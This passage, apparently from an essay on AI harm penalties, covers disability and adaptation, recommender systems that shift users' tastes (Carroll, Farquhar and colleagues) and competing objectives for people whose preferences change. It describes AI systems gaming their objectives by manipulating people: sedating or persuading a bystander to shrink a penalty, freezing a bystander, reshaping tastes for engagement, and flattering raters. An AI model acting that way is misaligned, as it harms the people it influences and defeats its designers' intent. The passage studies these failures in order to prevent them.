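The robot decides whether to injure the woman before anyone knows how she will adapt, so the penalty has to be based on a forecast. *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* argues that the best version of that view is that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. A forecast needs a claim about probability like this one, and much of the claim is compatible with Barnes's position. She accepts that, as things are now, disability tends to make people's lives go worse, and she notes its links with poverty, unemployment and isolation. The penalty is the same whether the woman loses out because of her legs or because her building has no lift, since either way the robot would be leaving her in that building without the use of her legs.

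In an invented example, the woman has 30 years to live, each worth 10 points to her. Before the injury, she thinks a year without walking would be worth 6. Her actual satisfaction is 6 points lower in the first year after the injury and 3 points lower in the second. After that, it stays 1 point lower if she adapts partly and returns to its old level if she adapts fully.

| What the penalty counts | She adapts partly | She adapts fully |
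|---|---|---|
| Value lost over 30 years, by her pre-action preferences | 120 | 120 |
| Satisfaction lost over 30 years | 37 | 9 |
| Satisfaction lost in the fifth year | 1 | 0 |

If the injury were worth 50 to the robot and β were 1, only the penalty in the top row would deter it. The 9 in the middle row consists entirely of transition costs, so these alone may be too small to protect someone who adapts well. The bottom row is even worse because it leaves out the two hardest years. A designer who checked on the woman after five years and found her content would conclude the robot had done nothing wrong.

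The top row may well be too high, as the healthy group's predictions about dialysis were. That does little damage when the robot can leave her alone, but it can lead to bad choices when an AI has to weigh one harm against another. Suppose a surgical system can amputate the woman's leg, or try an operation that will either save the leg or kill her. The penalty for her death would be 300, for 30 lost years at 10 each. If the penalty for amputation is 120, the system chooses the operation as long as the risk of death is below 40%. If the amputation penalty is 37, the risk has to be below about 12%. Riis and colleagues warn that people who don't know how well they would adapt may choose unnecessarily risky surgery, and an AI that used their preferences would make the same mistake.

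Economists distinguish decision utility, which people's choices reveal, from experience utility, which is how life feels as they live it. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) considers what role each should play in public policy, given that people adapt. One compromise for a harm penalty is to record people's preferences before the AI acts but after they have learned how others fared with the condition. The woman might then value a year without walking at 8 instead of 6, which would halve the penalty to 60. She should get this information from a doctor or from disabled people, because the robot could lower its own penalty by telling her only about those who had adapted best.

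A capability-based penalty counts the loss of walking whether or not the woman ends up minding it, so it doesn't depend on a forecast of happiness. It also covers an infant, who has no pre-action preferences about walking. But it can go wrong when a person's disability is part of a life she values. Suppose an AI gave a Deaf woman hearing without asking her. A list of abilities would show a gain, and a penalty that counts only losses would be zero, even though she might lose a way of communicating and a place in a community that mattered to her. Barnes points to writing on "Deaf Gain", the sensory, communicative and social experiences that Deaf people have, which a list of missing abilities leaves out. A penalty based on the woman's pre-action preferences would count her loss, and so would a penalty for lasting changes made without consent.

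Capability measures can also give disabled people less protection from further harm. If an AI had to sedate either a woman who can read but not walk or her neighbour who can do both, Heitzig and Potham's formula would give it a smaller penalty for sedating the woman, even if she values her life as much as her neighbour does. Her power would fall by 1 bit, and her neighbour's would fall by 1.58 bits. A designer could avoid this by giving a complete loss of agency the same penalty for everyone, however many options each person had before.

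### Judging the life that follows

Some years after the injury, the woman's old preferences can be a poor guide to what would harm her now. Suppose she has taken up wheelchair basketball and values an afternoon of it at 6, though before the injury she would have guessed 1. If the robot now blocks the way to the gym, a penalty based on her original preferences would count almost no loss. An AI that uses those preferences to measure the harm of the injury shouldn't also use them to decide what her present life is worth, or how much care to take not to disrupt it.

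If the designer updated the stored preferences, an AI would lower its penalty by changing what a person wanted, as in the case of the woman whom the robot persuaded to stay indoors. It may be safer to calculate the loss from each later act twice, by the person's original preferences and by her present ones, and use the larger figure. The penalty for blocking the gym would then reflect how much the injured woman values basketball now, and a robot that had talked someone out of her walks would still get the full penalty for blocking her door. The penalty for the injury itself would stay as it was on the day the robot caused it, however much the injured woman came to like her new life.

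## Recommender systems that gain by changing users' tastes

Engineers have tried scoring an AI's choices by people's earlier preferences as well as their present ones. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) did this with recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or articles a user sees next. A typical recommender earns reward when users engage with what it shows them, so it can gain by changing what they like, whereas sedating them would lower its reward. In simulation, the researchers estimated how different recommenders would change users' tastes, then trained new ones with a penalty on the change.

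### Why a change of taste can pay

Carroll and colleagues' simulation represents tastes and items as points on a circle. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the user's taste and the chosen item. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for an item at right angles to the user's taste and −1 for an item directly opposite it.

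A "myopic" recommender, which maximises only the next step's engagement, does best by showing what the user likes now. Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over longer periods. Tastes can change during those periods, partly because of what the recommender shows, and some tastes are easier to serve than others. More content may be available for them, or the people who hold them may react more strongly or choose more predictably.

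The simulation relies on predictability. A user with taste *u* picks item *x* with a probability proportional to

(share of *x* in the slate) × e^(β × engagement with *x*)

Here β measures how consistently the user picks what suits her. It peaks in two places on the circle, at 1 for tastes near 80° and at 4 for tastes near 270°. For a slate with equal amounts of every kind of content, the formula gives an average engagement of 0.45 per step for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. Suppose a recommender could move a user from 80° to 270° by showing three slates that produced no engagement. Total engagement over ten steps would then be about 6.0 instead of 4.5. A recommender trained to maximize the ten-step total would show those three slates, but a myopic one, which maximizes only immediate engagement, would not.

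The simulated users' tastes change because they expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt tastes that those slates would satisfy. They are a little like Elster's fox, who stopped wanting the grapes he couldn't reach. Unlike the fox, though, they are adapting to a program whose reward depends on how they adapt.

### The distance between two sets of tastes

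Engagement alone can't reveal the problem. A recommender that completely replaced a user's tastes would score well as long as the user engaged with the new content. Carroll and colleagues therefore score each chosen item twice, once by the user's tastes at that moment and once by a set of reference tastes:

distance = sum over all steps of the expected value of (*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ^ref)

Here, *x*ₜ is the item the user chooses at step *t*, *u*ₜ is her taste at that step, and *u*ₜ^ref is the reference taste. The dot stands for the engagement between an item and a taste. The distance is large if the user enjoys items that she would not have enjoyed with the reference tastes.

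Carroll and colleagues use two references. The simpler one is the user's initial preferences, her tastes before the recommender showed her anything. But people's tastes also change for ordinary reasons, so the other reference is the natural preference shift, the way her tastes would have developed without the recommender's influence. Ideally, this would describe someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how her own tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they instead use the tastes the user would have developed with a random recommender, which shows her the same broad mix of content whatever she does.

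For example, suppose a user's taste starts at 130°, would have drifted to 80° with a random recommender, and is at 270° after using the real one. She picks an item at 270°. Her engagement is 1 by her present taste, −0.77 (the cosine of 140°) by her initial taste, and −0.98 (the cosine of 190°) by the natural reference. This step adds 1.77 to the distance based on her initial taste and 1.98 to the distance based on the natural reference.

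The training objective is engagement minus a weighted amount of each distance. With a weight of one third on each, this equals the average of three scores: engagement measured by the user's present, initial and naturally shifted tastes. Carroll and colleagues weighted these three scores equally when they trained their penalised recommenders. The initial and naturally shifted tastes are both traced from the start of the user's contact with the recommender, so they don't reset daily like the baseline that kept the penalty for permanent sedation small.

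The distance alone would be a poor penalty for harm to a bystander. Suppose the delivery robot blocks the door and persuades the woman that walks are worth only 1. She spends the afternoon with her book, which is still worth 4 to her, so the distance is 4 − 4 = 0. The distance detects a new liking for what she gets but not a lost liking for what she can't have, which is how the fox's tastes changed. The combined objective does better because it also rewards the recommender for giving people what they used to like.

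### Lower engagement, smaller shifts

The simulated users' initial tastes cluster around 130°. With a random recommender, their tastes stay fairly spread out but drift towards 80°. Unpenalised reinforcement learning instead drives them to a region near 270°, where users are most predictable. The myopic recommender also pushes tastes that way, but less strongly.

In the first test, Carroll and colleagues gave the training program direct access to the simulated users and to the true rules for how their tastes changed. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users' histories.

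| How the score judges the chosen items | Myopic, no penalty | Myopic, penalised | Long-run, no penalty | Long-run, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 6.20 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | 3.61 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By natural preference shift | 2.01 | 3.10 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 12.90 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run recommender has the highest engagement and the lowest sum. Its choices were worth about zero judged by the tastes its users started with, and slightly below zero judged by the tastes they would have developed naturally. The penalised version was trained to maximise the sum, so its high sum is less informative than it looks. The experiment does show that, at least in this small world, a recommender can avoid most of the shift in tastes and still engage users.

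Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising might not accept it. The penalised recommender's feeds also scored higher by users' initial preferences than by their present ones, and the objective rewards this because the distance isn't cut off at zero.

### When the designer has to estimate tastes

No company can observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues ran a more realistic test in which a neural network had to estimate them. They used a mixture of older recommenders to generate 10,000 trajectories, each a record of ten slates and ten choices. They trained the network on 7,500 of these and kept 2,500 for checking. At each step, the network estimates the user's tastes from her history, and the choice formula converts that estimate into a prediction of what she will pick. Training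 adjusts the estimates until the predictions fit the choices. The network can then simulate how tastes would develop under an unreleased recommender.

The researchers trained new long-run recommenders on these simulated choices and scored them by the true rules. The penalised recommender had a sum of 15.52, and the unpenalised one had 3.36. Training with estimates therefore worked almost as well as training with full knowledge.

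The network was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a sum of 15.15 for the penalised recommender, close to the true figure, but 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than twice the true figure. On natural preference shift, it estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 1.48, when the true score was −1.83. The estimates still ranked the recommenders correctly, but a harm penalty depends on the size of the estimated harm. A designer who relied on these estimates would have set the penalty too low for the recommender that changed people most. One likely reason for the errors is that the older recommenders chose many of their slates at random, so the data contained few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction.

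The method also assumes that the designer knows the choice formula. Without some such assumption, different combinations of tastes and habits of choosing could explain the same clicks. When the researchers used a somewhat wrong formula, the estimates stayed fairly accurate, but larger errors in the formula made them worse. Real people's tastes also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users don't have. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which the recommender would gain by changing tastes, so the results can't show how often this happens on real platforms.

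The reference to initial preferences also discourages any change. Carroll and colleagues don't want a system that tries to keep people's tastes static, which is one reason they combine the references. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) adds to this worry with an economic model in which a consumer learns what she likes by trying things that a provider chooses to offer her. She can learn her preferences if the offers are varied enough, but may never learn them if the range is narrow. Someone who had never heard jazz would have no initial preference for it, so a recommender judged only by initial preferences would gain little by playing her some.

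*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a recommender's influence on users' tastes instead of penalizing it. One limit applies to the shift in a single step and another to the total shift over a period, both measured against a reference recommender. Without the second limit, a system could change someone's tastes a lot through small steps. Within the limits, tastes can change freely, so the system can introduce someone to jazz, but it could also use all of the permitted shift to make whichever change was most profitable.

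### Removing the incentive

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) don't try to work out how bad a change in a person's tastes is. They calculate the agent's reward as if its actions had not affected those tastes, so the agent has nothing to gain by changing them.

They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers can't easily specify a reward for it, as with a person's political beliefs, where ranking the possible values may itself be unethical. It is manipulable if deliberate action can easily turn it to bad ends. The designer first draws a diagram of causes and effects. If a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action through the delicate part to its reward, the agent has an incentive to control that part. A path-specific objective cuts the chain:

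ordinary objective = U(*a*, Z under *a*)

path-specific objective = U(*a*, Z under *ā*)

U is the agent's total reward, *a* is the action it is considering, Z is the delicate part of the world, and *ā* is a default action, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action that would earn the most reward if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default, while the rest of the world responded to the agent's action.

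Their example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which earns nothing in itself but clears the short path, and collects 10. The path-specific calculation treats the person's position as delicate and holds it fixed, so the short path remains blocked whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing the person and takes the long path for a reward of 1.

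A penalty of 11 for barging would also have worked, but the designer would have had to think of barging beforehand and set a penalty for it. That is hard to do for every way of influencing someone's beliefs or wishes.

The agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. In another version, it has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges the person into the river by accident. Once that happens, the calculation starts from that state, and the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable in many cases, since the path is now clear. However, the objective also gives the agent no reason to pull the person out.

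### Sedation as a means and as an accident

The same calculation applies to the delivery robot. Suppose its penalty uses reported frustration, the worst of the three measures in the first example, and β is 1. The designer treats the woman's wakefulness and wishes as delicate, and the default action is to leave her alone.

| What the robot does | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
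| Blocks the door | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks the door and sedates her | 5 | 3 |
| Blocks the door and persuades her that walks are worth 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Sedates her and stacks no crates | 0 | 0 |

Sedating her no longer lowers the penalty, because the calculation uses the frustration she would feel at the blocked door if she were awake and still wanted her walk. Isolating her also stops lowering the penalty, but only if the designer has included her means of complaining in the delicate part.

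The path-specific calculation improves in one respect on a penalty based on pre-action preferences. Under that penalty, the robot could still have a reason to persuade the woman if she then stopped pushing the crates aside. The path-specific calculation applies to the whole reward, including the reward for stacking crates, and assumes that she pushes them aside just as often after being persuaded, so it removes that advantage too.

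The problem doesn't return when the job lasts ten days. The calculation restarts at each decision, as the resetting baseline did, but on the first day the robot has to evaluate all ten days as if the woman would stay awake, so it can't plan to benefit from her being sedated on the second day.

The designer has to choose carefully what the delicate part includes. If it included the woman's frustration as well as her wishes, the penalty would vanish. Her door would be open under the default action and she wouldn't be frustrated, so the calculation would include no frustration however many crates the robot stacked.

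A path-specific objective does not protect the woman from harm that is a by-product. Suppose the robot can use a cleaning fluid that saves it time worth 1, but the fumes put her to sleep for the afternoon. An ordinary penalty based on her pre-action preferences would be 6, so the robot would choose another fluid. The path-specific calculation treats her as awake, so the penalty is 0 and the robot uses the fluid. The robot gains nothing from her sleep, so there is no incentive for the objective to remove, but the objective also does nothing to discourage the harm. Once she is asleep, the robot's next decision starts from that state, and a penalty based on frustration is 0 for blocking her door.

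Both kinds of harm occurred in Disempower-Grid, the simulated world where assistants learned to freeze a bystander. A path-specific objective would remove the benefit of freezing the bystander so that the user can move more predictably, because this uses the bystander as a means. It would not lower the score for pushing a box that frees the user and happens to trap the bystander.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it much. People's bodies aren't stable, since a careless robot can easily injure them. The woman's body isn't subtle either, because a designer can fairly easily specify that she shouldn't be drugged or hurt. It would make more sense to penalize the robot for any injury or loss of consciousness, and to use the path-specific method for her wishes,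 where nobody knows how large the penalty should be.

Estimating the objective is also difficult. No experiment can fully determine it beyond a single time step, because the designer would need to observe the same person both affected and unaffected by an action. Designers can calculate it in a simulation or approximate it with further assumptions. One approximation holds the delicate part at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an earlier proposal does this by learning a model of someone's preferences and then freezing it.

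### Drift without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated platform that David Krueger and others had built in 2020. The platform has ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender earns a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users become more interested in the kinds of article they see. Every ten steps, the training program replaces the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful ones. This favours recommenders that have made their users more predictable.

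The researchers treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, since they regard winning loyalty through good service as acceptable. They tried three ways of estimating how interests would have developed by default:

- keeping interests at their initial values
- simulating a recommender that picks articles at random
- assuming that each user's favourite topic grows slightly more popular at every step

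All three reduced the change in users' interests by the end of training, with little effect on recommendation accuracy or the growth in loyalty. The random recommender worked slightly better than the other two.

Interests still drifted, to some extent even when a program picked every article at random, because simulated users always come to like what they see. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift without any incentive to, because it shows people the same topics more often. Carroll and colleagues' penalty would count such a change whether or not it served a purpose, so it covers accidents that a path-specific objective misses. But the designer has to choose a reference to measure the change against and decide how much weight to give the result.

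### Feeds and chatbots tested on real people

Farquhar and colleagues suggested that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically about influences from many directions. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, they randomly assigned users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and 4,965 people completed the experiment, which lasted about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but did not measurably change party loyalties. So some political attitudes seem more stable than others, and a designer can't assume all of them are safe from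 side effects.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. The two groups had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so other differences between them may also have contributed.

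This result matters for the choice of baseline. If a company measured its recommender's influence by switching it off for existing users, it might find almost none, because the main effect had already happened. A resetting baseline hid permanent sedation in the same way. To avoid this problem, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating a user's initial tastes from her later choices, then simulating how those tastes would have developed from the beginning under a different recommender.

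The random recommender also has a near-equivalent in the real world. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a platform experiment in which treated users received recommendations based on preference weights drawn at random each day. The posts they saw were less popular than those shown to the control group, and the change was greatest for users whose preferences had been most extreme. A random feed is therefore a substantial intervention for some people, and it may be a poor stand-in for how their tastes would develop without a recommender.

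Some experiments have tried to improve people's attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to alter the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Five new ranking methods favoured material such as constructive posts or news from varied sources. On average, the methods narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar effect, of about 2 points, in a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people.

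A penalty on every departure from the usual course of people's attitudes would count these changes as much as a similar move towards hostility. To treat them differently, the designer would have to decide that less hostility is better, the kind of judgement that the distance measure and the path-specific method try to avoid. Users also reported slightly worse experiences, but the time they spent on the platforms barely changed. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues tested different methods from Carroll's penalty, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that influencing people less harmfully need not reduce engagement by anything like 30%.

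Talking to a chatbot can change how much people want AI companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to behave like a friend. Of the 3,534 people in their two trials, 2,028 were assigned to talk to a version of the model every weekday for four weeks. By the end, those given friendlier versions wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more, on a 100-point scale, than those given colder ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Four weeks with the friendlier versions brought no measurable benefit to emotional or social health. People found these versions more engaging at first, but that lead shrank by more than half.

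The researchers set the model's friendliness themselves, so the trials don't show that training for long-run engagement would produce the same behaviour. They do show that a chatbot rewarded for such engagement would have something to gain from this behaviour, because people's demand for the chatbot can grow even as they enjoy it less. The effect was strongest at a moderate level of friendliness, and Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to that level.

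Language models can also stand in for users. *SimUSER* (2025) describes a simulation in which 50 such agents browsed a film service that recommended only action and horror. After about 20 pages, they began to rate those genres higher and most of the genres unlike them lower. A company could use agents like these to look for shifts in taste before trying a new recommender on real people. It would first have to compare the agents' behavior with that of real users. A language model may have learned from its training data that people come to like what they see often, and may reproduce that pattern even where real viewers would get bored.

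## Which of a person's changing preferences should judge an AI's influence

The penalty for recommender systems gave equal weight to a user's present tastes, her initial tastes and the tastes she would have developed naturally. Equal weights are convenient, but they don't settle which of these tastes should count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) posed this question more generally and compared eight answers.

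Their opening example is a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. The assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one. The choice is harder if the assistant has spent the time between them soothing her worries about her health, having learned in training that this satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She does end up satisfied, but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the rule.

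### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one reward function throughout, but Carroll and colleagues give each of a person's possible cognitive states its own reward function. A cognitive state, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's behaviour, such as his preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, the outside world or both. Each reward function can score any step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk.

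In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At the next step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist if the AI showed him the theories and has his original values if it did nothing. Each version of Bob scores the AI's actions as follows.

| Whose values | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's values as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

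Over ten steps, an AI that always shows him conspiracy theories scores −1,000 by his original values and 1,000 by his new ones. An AI that never shows him any scores 100 by his original values and −1,000 by his new ones. No behaviour is best by both sets of values. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous".

Suppose the designer scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original values and objects to it. Each of the next nine scores 100, so the total is 800, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. The AI makes up for the initial loss by the third step. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases in which a person can change once and never change back. If the changed person would give the AI a higher average score in the long run than the original person ever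 could, then an AI that plans far enough ahead will change him, however much the change lowers its score at first.

Concluding that Bob is better off because he gains more than he loses assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale. Adding the scores also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. If the original Bob knew how the designer would add them up, he could report −10,000 instead of −100, and the conspiracy theorist could reply with a larger number of his own.

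In another of their examples, the AI's influence is harder to defend. At each step, a person's original self gives the AI 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing him, while his changed self gives it 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing him. Both selves would rather the AI did nothing, but the changed self gives higher scores. Over ten steps, the AI earns 50 points by leaving him alone and 185 by changing him at once and keeping him changed until the last step. An AI that maximizes its total score therefore does something neither self wants.

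### Eight objectives and a reluctant poet

Bob's original values seem like the ones that should decide his case, but the answer is less obvious in a second case, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would hate it, and by his new values every further step of that life would score −10.

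The table gives the best behaviour under each of the eight objectives, for an AI that meets Bob and Derek before either has changed.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | With Bob, the AI | With Derek, the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Shows conspiracy theories | Pushes him towards poetry until the last step |
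| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how his values develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him towards poetry |
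| Privileged reward | One self that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Final reward gives an AI the most freedom to influence people. With Bob, it favours conspiracy theories even if the AI acts only once, because Bob already believes them by the time he looks back. With Derek, the AI stops pushing at the last step, presumably so that he becomes ambitious again in time to approve of his years as a poet. The objective ignores how people came to hold their later view, although people often do judge things better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think a common way of training chatbots comes close to this objective. People compare finished responses, and training favours the ones they prefer, so a model can be rewarded for flattering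 them or hiding information from them.

Myopic reward removes any gain from plans that take several steps, but some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but damages the user's trust later. A longer horizon would reveal that damage, which is one reason YouTube tried planning further ahead.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a program picks one video at a time, always choosing the one it expects to lead to the longest viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if its owner keeps retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving the same way as a system that plans the whole session.

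### Why initial preferences can lock people in

Under initial reward, Bob's original preferences determine the score, even if the AI changes what he wants. Like a penalty based on pre-action preferences, this stops the AI from gaining simply by making someone easier to please.

Relying on initial preferences works poorly if the AI meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist. His initial preferences then favour conspiracy theories, so the AI keeps showing them to him. If he returned to the values he held before, the AI would try to convert him again. Similarly, if a therapy chatbot learned what a user wanted while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, it would keep encouraging those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

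Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", adapting the term "value lock-in", which usually refers to advanced AI fixing the values of a whole society. Asking people again from time to time what they want may not end the lock-in, because someone whom an AI has kept in one state of mind may repeat that he wants to stay there.

Judging by initial preferences can also lead an AI to change people. Under this standard, Derek's ambition is a reason to push him into a life he will hate. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. This plan fully satisfies his initial preferences, but it leaves him worried and disappointed, and he scores the result at −5 by his new preferences.

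Protecting someone's initial tastes may even involve restricting her. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person and a robot playing the cooking game Overcooked, in which each soup takes three onions. The person comes to enjoy whichever job she does, either putting onions in pots or serving the soup, but at first she likes only serving. A robot scored by her enjoyment at the time has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions, because she would then enjoy three actions per soup instead of one. Like Elster's fox, she would learn to want what is left to her. A robot scored by her initial preferences has a reason to keep her from ever handling an onion, in case she comes to like it, so she would never find out what else she might have wanted.

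A harm penalty is less prone to lock-in than a reward, because it counts gains as zero. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a steady supply of conspiracy theories is better than inaction under his initial values. The penalty is therefore zero whether the AI keeps him converted or lets him recover, so it gives the AI no reason to prevent his recovery. But it doesn't stop an AI that has some other reason to keep him converted, such as a feed that earns more from believers. A penalty based on the values he would have recovered naturally would be 110 at every step after the first.

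The main limitation of the natural shifts objective is that it can't register an improvement on what would have happened anyway. If Bob would never have recovered by himself, his conversion becomes the standard. The objective also gives the same bad result as initial reward in Derek's case, because he would have stayed ambitious without the AI.

### Objectives that forbid most influence

The two objectives that leave both Bob and Derek alone do so by ruling out most influence. Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI to change how a person's values develop, even for the better. ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which Carroll and colleagues also introduced, allows influence only if every self the person could become would score the outcome at least as highly as inaction. Among the behaviours that pass this test, the AI must choose one where no alternative would be better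 for one self without being worse for another.

In one example of ParetoUD, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad of either choice after making it, and every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. In most of the paper's other examples, though, ParetoUD only allows the AI to do nothing. An AI tutor or therapist could hardly work under such a rule, because its job is to change people.

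For a bystander, that much caution has little downside. The woman at the door never asked the delivery robot to improve her, and the robot can do its job without changing her tastes. If it persuades her to stay in with her book, she loses 2 by her original preferences, so ParetoUD forbids the persuasion, however pleased she would be afterwards. A similar rule calculates her loss by both her original and her present preferences and uses the larger figure. ParetoUD goes further because it also takes into account preferences she might never have.

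### Two cases with the same numbers

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula of this kind can be right in every case. They compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She scores a nudge at −100 while she is tired, but at 100 once she has exercised and feels energised. She then wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and doesn't want it to.

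Diana's scores and the rules for how she changes are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and that Diana's trainer should probably nudge her. A formula that uses only the scores and the rules of change has to treat both cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

One reply is that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, and a complete set of scores would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but think it would be very hard to collect everything relevant, especially as scores. The reply does suggest that the designer has to add facts about consent, disclosure and truth, which neither set of scores includes. Diana may have chosen to have a trainer, and she can know exactly how it influences her. Conspiracy theories may work on Bob only because he mistakes false claims for true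 ones.

### When "before" is

A designer who relies on earlier preferences also has to decide how early. Suppose the woman at the door always values her book at 4. On the robot's first visit, it persuades her to lower the value she places on a walk from 6 to 4.5. She still prefers walking, so she goes out. On the second visit, it persuades her to lower that value to 3.5, and from then on she stays in and reads. The designer can measure her loss by the preferences she had before the first visit or by those she has at the start of each visit.

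| Session | Value of a walk, start → end | What she does | Loss by her original preferences | Loss by preferences re-read each session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 → 4.5 | Walks | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 → 3.5 | Reads | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 to 10, each | 3.5 → 3.5 | Reads | 2 | 0 |

Over ten sessions, the robot's penalty is 18 by her original preferences and 0.5 by the re-read ones. Re-reading also gives slow persuasion a smaller penalty. If the robot had talked the value down from 6 to 3.5 in a single session, the penalty would have been 2. If it had gradually brought the value down to 4.1 before the session when she changed her mind, the penalty would have been 0.1. A baseline that resets each day caused a similar problem in the ten-day example, but this one comes from how the designer scores events, so it would remain even if the designer compared every afternoon with a world in which the robot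 had never arrived.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that some current AI methods treat one set of values as a permanent target, while personalised assistants use whatever preferences they infer for the user at the time. It argues that neither approach accounts for changes in the user or in society.

Carroll and colleagues also consider an AI that makes a new plan at every step, re-reading the person's current preferences and using them to judge everything that follows. It encourages Derek while he longs to be a poet and stops once he hates it, so it has the advantage of not holding him to an ambition he has given up. But it leaves Bob alone only until something else converts him, and then supplies him with conspiracy theories indefinitely.

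The earliest answers aren't always the best either. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in people's moral preferences over time, which an AI should normally take into account, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Some people are still working out what they think when a researcher first asks them, so their later decisions reflect better-formed preferences. Others answer inconsistently. These cases call for different remedies, such as giving some answers more weight or using methods that tolerate noise, so a designer has to know why the answers changed before choosing one.

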